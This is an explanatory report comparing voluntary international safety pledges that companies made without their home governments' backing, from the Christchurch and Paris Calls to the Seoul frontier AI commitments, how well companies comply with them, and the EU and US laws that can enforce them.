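# When companies commit to safety measures their home governments decline to endorse

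## What counts as a pledge the home government declines to endorse?

An international safety pledge is a public promise to limit some harm that crosses borders, such as the spread of terrorist videos, the loss of the ozone layer or the misuse of artificial intelligence. Companies make these promises alone, in industry groups, or in texts that governments also sign. A company's own government is often among the signatories, but sometimes it is not. In May 2019, five of the largest American technology companies promised to work to keep terrorist content off their services, and the United States declined to sign the same text. AI developers have since made cross-border promises, most prominently in Seoul in 2024, which also raise the question of how much a promise matters without the support of the signer's government.

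A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and a host government is that of any other country where it operates or sells. The US government is Google's home government, and the British government is one of its many host governments. A pledge is a public promise about conduct that no law required the company to make. A platform that deletes a video because a statute requires it to is therefore not keeping a pledge, and the deletion is not evidence that it would keep one.

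### Four kinds of non-endorsement

A home government can fail to endorse a pledge in four ways. The clearest is to refuse at the outset, as the United States did in 2019 with the Christchurch Call, a pledge on terrorist content.

A government that doesn't respond to a pledge leaves less of a record than one that refuses it. When France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, more than 50 states endorsed it, by the Council of Europe's count, but the United States did not. Absence can be hard to distinguish from refusal. Axios' *U.S. joins global cybersecurity partnership ignored by Trump* (2021) describes the earlier US position as "ignored" in the headline and "declined to sign up" in the story.

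Countries usually abandon a commitment after a change of government. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies and treaties. One of them was the UN climate convention, according to *STATEMENT* (2026) from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. Any American company that still keeps a climate pledge based on the convention's goals now does so without its government's backing.

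In open opposition, a government acts against the conduct its companies have promised. *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership*, an essay from DFRLab, a research lab at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes an example. Hours after turning down the Christchurch Call, the Trump administration began collecting complaints of "censorship" by Facebook, Google and Twitter, with a view to possible regulation. The essay traces this initiative mainly to Facebook's ban on white nationalist speech, which the company imposed in response to the Christchurch attack. The administration was threatening companies over the kind of removal they had just promised abroad, although it was not targeting the Call itself.

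A company loses some prestige and perhaps some help when its home government stays away from a pledge, but if the government opposes the company for making it, the pledge may become hard to keep.

### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched it live. Facebook's deputy general counsel reported in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) that the first user complaint arrived 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after the broadcast had ended, and that the original drew about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. Copies were the larger problem, and Facebook removed about 1.5 million of them in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload, so up to 300,000 reached the site before they were removed. The matching software failed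 to detect some copies, particularly screen recordings, and the company had to add audio matching to find them.

Two months later, on 15 May, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, presented the Christchurch Call in Paris. Computerworld's *Facebook, Google back ‘Christchurch Call’ in wake of terror attack* listed 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies as its first supporters. The American names were Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, which Google owns. The other two, Dailymotion and Qwant, are French. (DFRLab's essay has seven of the eight based in the United States, which is one too many.)

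Governments and companies made different promises. Under the Christchurch Call, governments undertook to counter the causes of extremism through education and work against inequality, to enforce the laws they already had, to encourage news media to cover attacks without amplifying them, and to "consider" further action, which might include regulation. The companies took on the more specific duties:

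- to prevent the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, and to remove it immediately and permanently;
- to publish their rules, enforce them, and hear appeals from users whose posts they take down;
- to act at once on the particular risk of livestreaming;
- to report regularly, with a clear method, on how much they find and remove;
- to review whether their algorithms push users towards such material.

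Together, the two groups promised research, help for smaller platforms, cooperation with police and a process for responding quickly after an attack. None of it was legally binding, as Fouquet and Viscusi (2019) reported from the summit in *Facebook, Twitter, and Alphabet Join Global Pledge to Combat Online Hate Speech*.

### The free-speech objection

The White House praised the effort but said it was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement". Euronews noted that this set the United States apart from Britain, Japan, Australia, Germany and other allies, and that the White House cited freedom of expression and of the press as the obstacle.

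The statement did not explain the obstacle in detail, but a legal analysis at Just Security, an American forum on law and security policy, did. The United States has long declined to call on itself or anyone else to do what the First Amendment forbids, even in texts with no legal force. It does not want to make promises it knows it cannot keep, or to weaken its standing when it argues for free speech abroad. Earlier administrations had acted the same way over a UN conference on racism in 2009 and a UN resolution on the glorification of Nazism in 2016.

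The Call never defined "terrorist and violent extremist content". American law permits bans on incitement to imminent violence and on true threats, but the undefined phrase could cover much more, including journalism and the speech of dissidents. The joint commitments made this problem worse, because a government that helps a company block lawful speech before it is posted comes close to prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion. Just Security also criticised the organisers for excluding civil society groups from the drafting until the day before adoption, though the White House had not raised that point.

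DFRLab replied that a close reading of the Call does not support the objection. Nothing in the Call requires a government to write a speech code, and every action under it must respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. The lab also noted that in May 2017 the same administration had joined the other G7 countries in a pledge against terrorist misuse of the internet, with policies the lab considered virtually identical. In the lab's view, the difference was that the terrorists were Islamic State in 2017 and white nationalists in 2019.

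The text partly supports both sides. The governments' own promises are soft, as DFRLab argued, and an American administration could have met most of them without doing anything new. But DFRLab did not address the joint promises on uploads, where Just Security saw the constitutional problem. The G7 precedent is harder to dismiss.

The United States' later decision to join also weakens the objection. It joined in May 2021, under President Biden, with a reservation that it would take no steps that violated the freedoms of speech and association protected by the First Amendment, or reasonable expectations of privacy. Just Security had described American governments using the same device when they ratified human rights treaties in the 1990s. The United States could therefore have signed in 2019 and kept its constitutional position. The free-speech concern was probably a real reason for caution,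 but it did not force the government to refuse.

Even if valid, the objection applied only to the government. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so Facebook could promise to delete violent but lawful material without violating the Constitution. A home government may therefore decline to endorse a pledge for reasons that don't apply to its companies, and it may do so without disapproving of the pledge. Ardern took the American statement as considerable support for the Call's principles.

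### What the companies did

On the day of the summit, the five American companies published a nine-step plan, which Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* sets out in full. Each company would ban terrorist content in its terms of use, give users a clear way to report it, invest in detection, put "appropriate checks" on livestreaming and publish regular transparency reports. Together they would develop shared tools, write a crisis protocol, educate the public and support research into hate and extremism. The plan has no deadlines, numerical targets or outside body to check the results, and a company could satisfy several of the steps with very little effort.

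The companies did act, both individually and together. Facebook announced that anyone who broke its most serious rules would lose access to livestreaming for a set period after a single offence. The companies worked together mainly through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017 and which became an independent organisation after the attack. It runs a shared database of hashes, short digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one member adds the hash of a terrorist video, the others can find copies on their own services without exchanging the video itself. GIFCT's members also wrote a Content Incident Protocol, which alerts them all when a killer's own footage of an attack is spreading online. Some of this would have happened without the Call. The database predates it, and DFRLab observed at the time that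 many of the promised measures were already under way.

The alarm was first activated in October 2019, when a gunman in Halle, Germany, broadcast his attack on Twitch, a streaming service that Amazon owns. Twitch took 35 minutes to remove the original stream, according to motoring.co.za's *How Twitch took down Buffalo shooter’s stream in under 2 minutes*. The second activation followed a shooting in Glendale, Arizona, in May 2020.

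The hardest test came on 14 May 2022, when a gunman who had modelled himself on the Christchurch attacker killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed it on Twitch. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that Twitch cut the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began and that no more than 28 people had watched any of it. News reports compared this with Christchurch, and Hadero (2022), for the Associated Press, contrasted Twitch's two minutes with 17 minutes on Facebook. If anything, that comparison understates the difference, because on Sonderby's figures the 2019 broadcast lasted 17 minutes in full, so nobody had cut it off. Twitch's own record, from 35 minutes in Halle to under two in Buffalo, is a better measure of progress, though it covers only one service and two events.

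According to the ADL, an American group that monitors extremism, the shooting began at 2:30 p.m. GIFCT activated its protocol at 4:52 p.m., almost two and a half hours later. Over the next day its members added hashes for about 870 visually distinct items, including 130 videos. Meanwhile, Alabama Public Radio (2022) reported, one copy of the video on Streamable, a video-hosting site, passed 3 million views before the site removed it. By 19 May Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, had found 105 unique copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms. Many people reached the footage by following links on large platforms to small sites that were outside GIFCT and had no access to its database.

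GIFCT knew about this weakness before the attack. In *Incident Response* (2022), its review of the episode, GIFCT acknowledged that it had announced the year before that it would add links and PDF manifestos to the database, but that neither was ready in time. Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who advises the Counter Extremism Project, said the failure of 2019 had been repeated "despite years of promises from the tech industry" (quoted in the project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*).

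Ofcom's two findings on how much the pledge mattered are hard to reconcile. It credited the Call, GIFCT and similar schemes with a "notable impact" on the spread of attack footage since Christchurch, and some of the experts it interviewed agreed. Later in the same report, it compared Buffalo with a shooting in Memphis in September 2022. GIFCT had raised the alarm both times, yet the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom inferred that the industry's response had played very little role in the difference, and thought the devotion of a small far-right following mattered more. This second finding rests on only two attacks, and it concerns why one video spread further than the other rather than how far both would have spread with no system in place. At most, the evidence shows that the companies became much faster at stopping a live broadcast but remained poor at containing copies.

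Two further facts complicate the credit. First, by 2022 Twitch also had a legal duty in Britain, a host country, where rules in force since November 2020 require video platforms established there to protect users from terrorist material. Ofcom questioned Twitch about Buffalo and decided not to open a formal investigation. Second, the United States had joined the Call in May 2021, a year before Buffalo. The companies had made their promises and built most of the machinery before the United States joined, so the Call was an unendorsed pledge from May 2019 to May 2021, but its best-documented test came after that period.

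### The Call today

The hash database and incident response still operate, and GIFCT (2026) lists them among its four main tools. In May 2024 New Zealand and France moved the Christchurch Call into a new foundation in Wellington, and the NZ Herald reported that New Zealand's public funding would stop at the end of June. New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT, counts more than 50 countries and international organisations and ten companies as supporters.

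It is unclear whether the United States is still one of them in any active sense. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the January withdrawals describes a review of intergovernmental organisations, conventions and treaties, and does not state whether the order affects the Call. A voluntary pledge does not fit easily into any of those categories, and a government can easily neglect one without leaving it.

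### The Paris Call

The Paris Call followed a similar course. Macron launched it on 12 November 2018, and 130 corporations and industry groups endorsed it alongside the first 50 or so states. Microsoft and Google signed it, but the Trump administration did not. On 10 November 2021 Vice President Kamala Harris announced in Paris that the United States would support it. *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security* (Price, 2021), the State Department's statement that day, presented the decision as part of a renewed American engagement with the world. US support came three years after the launch, compared with two for the Christchurch Call. In both cases it came under a new president, and there is little sign that the companies' example had persuaded the previous one.

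The two pledges differ in how much they required of a company. Supporters of the Paris Call promised to improve the security of products, help prevent interference in elections, curb online mercenaries and strengthen international standards. A company can improve its products by itself, but much of the rest depends on states and criminals. Outsiders can partly check compliance with the Christchurch Call by timing how long a video stays up. It is much harder to say what Microsoft would have had to do to break the Paris Call, and companies can easily make a promise that nobody can catch them breaking, whether or not their government joins them.

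### Enforcement, pressure and signalling

Both episodes raise the same three questions, about enforcement, pressure and signalling. The first is whether a court, a regulator, a customer or an industry body can hold a company to a promise that its home government never backed. GIFCT illustrates the difficulty, since its operating board at the time of Ofcom's review consisted of the four companies that had founded it. The second is what a home government can do to a company that promises more than the government wants, from the complaint-gathering of 2019 to much stronger measures. The third is what rivals, users and other states can learn from the promise, which depends largely on whether it would have been too burdensome for an insincere company to make.

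The Christchurch Call and the Paris Call are strict cases, meaning cross-border safety pledges that companies made or kept while their home government did not endorse them. So few others meet that definition that strict cases alone cannot settle any of these questions. Most of the evidence on enforcement, in particular, has to come from comparison cases, which lack one part of the definition but involve the same mechanism. For example, a clothing brand may have a code of conduct for foreign factories that its home government never declined to endorse. Such a code can still show what makes a company keep a promise that no law at home required, but not how the company would behave if that government wanted the promise broken.

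## Which AI safety pledges have companies made without their governments?

On 21 May 2024, 16 developers agreed to the main international safety pledge in AI, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nine of the 16 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China). Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia and Magic (United States) and MiniMax and 01.AI (China).

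Britain and South Korea, the summit's hosts, secured and announced these promises, but only companies signed them. Other governments never had to accept or reject the companies' text. The best evidence of their positions is a separate statement that ministers issued at the same summit, along with the statements from later summits. It is therefore harder to establish that a government declined to endorse the promises than it was for the Christchurch Call, which companies and governments supported together.

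### What the companies promised in Seoul

The pledge, as it appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, has three outcomes:

- Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They set thresholds, meaning levels of risk they would find intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what they will do if a model reaches one.
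- Companies are accountable for this work, and give it staff, clear responsibilities and enough resources.
- Companies tell the public how they are carrying it out, unless disclosure would increase the risk or give away sensitive commercial information. They share further detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

Each company had to demonstrate all this in a published safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework states which AI risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published one, but they can't easily check most of the pledge.

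The most demanding promise is that a company will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot reduce the model's risks below its own thresholds. However, the company chooses the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so a developer that set them high enough would never have to stop. As partial protection against this, companies must explain their thresholds and give specific examples, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Companies may change their approach over time, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

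Under the pledge, a company should consider its home government's test results, take its advice on thresholds "as appropriate", and align those thresholds with any relevant international agreements the government has joined. A company can still carry out most of the pledge if its government takes no interest. But if the government stays out of international agreements, the company has fewer of them to align its thresholds with.

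The signatories also reaffirmed eight existing practices, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and labelling AI-generated images. These are almost the same commitments that many of the American companies had made to the White House in 2023.

### Zhipu and the Chinese government

The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement. These governments agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for instance by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight, and promised to work on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories, which include the United States, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The first group of companies had six home governments, and all of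 them except China's signed the statement.

That left Zhipu as the only original signatory whose government had not signed the parallel statement. Zhipu is a Beijing company founded in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It now calls itself Z.ai and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Zhipu is a strict case, but a mild one, because there is no sign that Beijing objected to what the company had promised. China sent officials, researchers and company representatives to Seoul, and the British hosts recorded that it took part in the discussions. Six months earlier, it had signed the declaration from the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain.

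Seven months later, in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made a similar pledge at home by signing the AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives in English. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, as well as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three that are also on the Seoul list. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research the risks of newer systems such as AI agents.

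Much of this closely resembles the Seoul text, which Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thought had directly inspired it. The main omission is a red line, since Chinese signatories agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but do not promise to withhold a model that exceeds them. They also have no deadline for publishing a framework. Singer suggested that Beijing wanted to show it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

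Beijing backed the Chinese pledge, but only implicitly. The industry ministry guides the alliance that organised the pledge, and the think tank that announced it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the ministry. In July 2025 the academy's president presented a revised version at a conference in Shanghai, where a deputy mayor and an official from a state planning body also spoke. The revision added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, although AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged the change slight.

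The ministry's involvement matters because voluntary pledges in China sometimes become law. According to Singer, the same alliance's recommendations and self-discipline pledge of 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs such a pledge may reasonably expect regulation to follow, which gives it a reason to comply that is largely unrelated to its reputation abroad. The Chinese commitments are a comparison case because they are domestic pledges that the home government quietly supports.

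### Paris and New Delhi

The American signatories had their government's support at first. The Biden administration signed the Ministerial Statement in Seoul and was in office for most of the time companies had to write the frameworks. In February 2025 the new Trump administration refused to join the Paris summit's statement, and Vice President JD Vance complained at the summit of "hand-wringing about safety".

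The Paris statement was separate from the Seoul commitments, so the United States' refusal to sign it did not cancel anything the companies had promised. But the US government had turned against the idea behind those commitments, that severe risks should come first. From then on, the American signatories were strict cases, because they kept or broke their pledge without their government's support. The Christchurch Call is a clearer example, because the United States declined to endorse the Call itself.

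At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, also argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and holds back competition, and warned other countries against "purely symbolic" international efforts. A day later India released the non-binding New Delhi Declaration, which the United States nonetheless supported. China, which had been almost absent from the summit, also supported it. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted 88 countries and international organisations behind it.

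Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the speech with the signature. The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, so Washington may accept loose cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The subject had also changed. The New Delhi text is mainly about spreading AI's economic and social benefits, and safety is secondary, so an administration that disliked talk of risk had less to object to.

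Leading frontier developers and several Indian companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They made two main promises. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to strengthen the testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultures.

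In Seoul, companies had promised to decide in advance which risks would make them stop. Neither of the New Delhi promises would require a company to delay or withhold a model. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve performance in Indian languages. Anthropic disclosed at the summit that India had become its second-largest market. Multilingual testing might reveal some safety failures, but Perrigo (2026) found in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

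Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, said delegates in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but none of this had reached the official outcome. New Delhi is a comparison case, since the companies did not go noticeably further than a government that had signed the accompanying declaration.

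### Who has published a safety framework?

Of the 20 companies on the Seoul list, 12 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

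The count closest to the Paris deadline comes from an early 2025 version of METR's list. It already named the same 12 companies, but xAI's framework was only a draft until August 2025, so at most 12 met the deadline. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. No other signatory had joined the list by December, so the deadline seems to have worked on the companies that were going to publish at all.

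American companies complied most often. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere, including none of the three from China. Home governments' attitudes in 2024 do not explain the results in other countries. France signed the Ministerial Statement and hosted the summit that set the deadline, yet Mistral published nothing. (Mistral has since signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework for regulators.) The Emirates also signed, but only one of its two companies published a framework. With so few companies outside the United States, the pattern could easily have other causes, such as company size or how close a company is to the frontier.

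Sources conflict on whether Zhipu has published a framework. In November 2025 an indicator from the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed its framework as published and partly implemented. That appears to be a mistake, because METR had found no framework, and Zhipu itself said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had not yet published an official one.

The same survey suggests that Zhipu does some of what it promised. The company reported a safety team with more than ten technical staff, a tested system for withdrawing a faulty model within 12 hours, and a live emergency drill in the past year. It also said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not released the plan because the field was changing quickly. All of this is self-reported. Without a framework, outsiders cannot tell what risk would lead Zhipu to hold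 back a model, which was the central question in Seoul.

### How outside reviewers grade the frameworks

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

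The scores are low, but the test is hard. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54 per cent. The scores are also based on documents rather than conduct, so a careless company can outscore a careful one by writing a better document. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent.

The Seoul signatories had agreed that others should be able to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. The Seoul text allows revisions but requires companies to publish their reasons, so an unexplained weakening breaks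 the pledge even if the change was sensible.

xAI provides the clearest example. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 with results on cyber tests that exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, despite having promised to share such results.

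The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers fewer companies and uses more kinds of evidence. A panel of seven experts graded nine developers on material available up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Zhipu a D- and Mistral an F.

The panel also graded two Chinese companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, and each received the same grade as a company that did. Alibaba received a D-, as did Zhipu, and DeepSeek received an F, as did Mistral. None of the four has published a framework.

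The index's strongest criticism is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous, and that some now take account of what competitors are doing. The Seoul text has no exception based on competitors' actions. The Future of Life Institute warned that tying pledges to what competitors do encourages a collective race to the bottom.

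### The White House commitments as a comparison

For comparison, the 2023 White House commitments show how some of the same companies performed on pledges made to the American government, which had asked for them and fully supported them. Seven companies made these pledges in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments covered matters such as red-teaming, the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the labelling of AI-generated content and public reporting.

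In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

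The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero, and best on labelling, where the average was 92 per cent. The labelling average is inflated because half the companies had no audio or image models to label and passed automatically. Some of the zeros for protecting model weights may be too low, since a company can guard its weights well without describing how.

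Ten of these companies also signed the Seoul commitments:

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety framework grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
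| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| IBM | 53% | none published | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| Inflection AI | 37% | none published | not graded |

Every company with a percentage score for both pledges did far better on the one that Washington endorsed. But the two studies measured different things on different scales, so the gap does not show that endorsement made companies comply. Wang and colleagues awarded a point wherever a company's documents met a minimum standard, even if its other conduct suggested it was not complying. Stelling and colleagues compared written plans with the practice of industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. Because of these differences, OpenAI would probably have scored much higher on Wang's test than on Stelling's regardless of who was president.

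Both studies also lack a baseline, which matters because companies are more willing to make promises they expect to keep, with or without their government's support. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so at least part of their compliance was not a result of the pledge. The White House scores have a similar problem. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better.

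The order of the companies is more informative than the gap between the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest scores in both columns of percentages, Nvidia and Cohere have the lowest among companies with a framework, and only Meta's rank changes much. This consistency across the two pledges suggests that the differences depend more on the company than on who endorsed the pledge. Both studies relied on published text, so the differences may also reflect large developers having more staff to write policy documents.

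A fairer test would use the eight practices that appear in both pledges. Wang and colleagues scored companies on these practices using evidence from before the Trump administration took office. Scoring the same companies again with the same indicators would show whether their scores have fallen since. It would still be hard to isolate the effect of the US government's change of position, because competition intensified over the same period and new laws in Europe and some American states began to require part of what the companies had promised voluntarily.

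## Which laws can make a company keep a voluntary pledge?

Signing a pledge at a summit does not usually give anyone the right to sue the company for breaking it. Courts enforce contracts, in which each side gives something in return, and the Seoul signatories exchanged nothing with the host governments. A pledge can still have legal consequences. A host government may impose a duty that covers the same conduct. Consumer and securities laws punish companies that mislead customers or investors about what they do. Some American states now require AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

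### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever it has its headquarters. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which 13 independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025.

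The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission offers companies that sign less paperwork and more legal certainty, because they can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must prove compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

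The code's chapter on safety and security includes a commitment similar to the central Seoul promise. A signatory must write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks it would accept, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company proposes its own criteria, as it did in Seoul, but it must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

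Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories have signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. All eight were still on the European Commission's list in September 2026. The list had shrunk from 28 names to 21, but the missing companies were small firms rather than frontier developers.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it said that chapter promoted AI safety but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It therefore accepted the part that most resembles what it had promised in Seoul, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that decline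 to sign give up the legal certainty that signatories enjoy.

Meta signed no part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, so it was apparently willing to make safety promises, but not ones that a regulator would use to judge it.

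According to Bloomberg, the US mission to the EU pressed the Commission and several European governments in April 2025 not to adopt the draft code as it stood. Two months earlier in Paris, Vance had made the administration's broader complaint that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and had objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

The American companies' decision to sign the code is a strict case, because they chose to sign a safety text that their home government opposed. Their conduct since then is a comparison case, because binding law now requires most of what the code describes, so complying does not show that a company keeps voluntary promises.

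The Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, examine a model and order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Shortly before these powers began, the EU amended the Act, delaying the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to mistake it for a general slowdown in enforcement. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment also gave the AI Office sole oversight of systems whose developer made the underlying model. A company that runs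 a chatbot on its own model therefore answers to one regulator instead of many national ones.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it shows that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, but breaking the code is not in itself an offence. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, and a developer can avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe.

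### Consumer law at home

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal statute that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the policy it adopted in 1983, the FTC establishes deception by proving that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers, that those consumers interpreted it reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered harm.

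A company cannot defend itself by arguing that it was free to stay silent. For years the FTC brought deception cases against American companies that claimed to follow voluntary transatlantic privacy frameworks but had let their certification lapse or had never obtained it. The comparison is imperfect, because the US government had negotiated those frameworks and wanted them to work.

A promise is harder to police than a claim about the present, since a company can sincerely make a promise and later change its mind. The FTC would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that customers reasonably took it as a description of what the company was already doing. Safety frameworks are open to the second argument because they describe current procedures as well as future intentions.

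The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order against the practice, and large penalties become possible only if the company breaks the order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

#### Nike v. Kasky

Deception law covers commercial statements, so a company may argue that its safety pledge is instead a contribution to public debate. The leading case on that defence involved Nike. In the late 1990s, Nike answered reports of abuse at its suppliers in Asia with press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials. It made several claims, including that the workers received lawful wages and were protected from physical and sexual abuse. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998 under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. He did not claim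 any personal loss, because California then allowed anyone to sue on behalf of the public.

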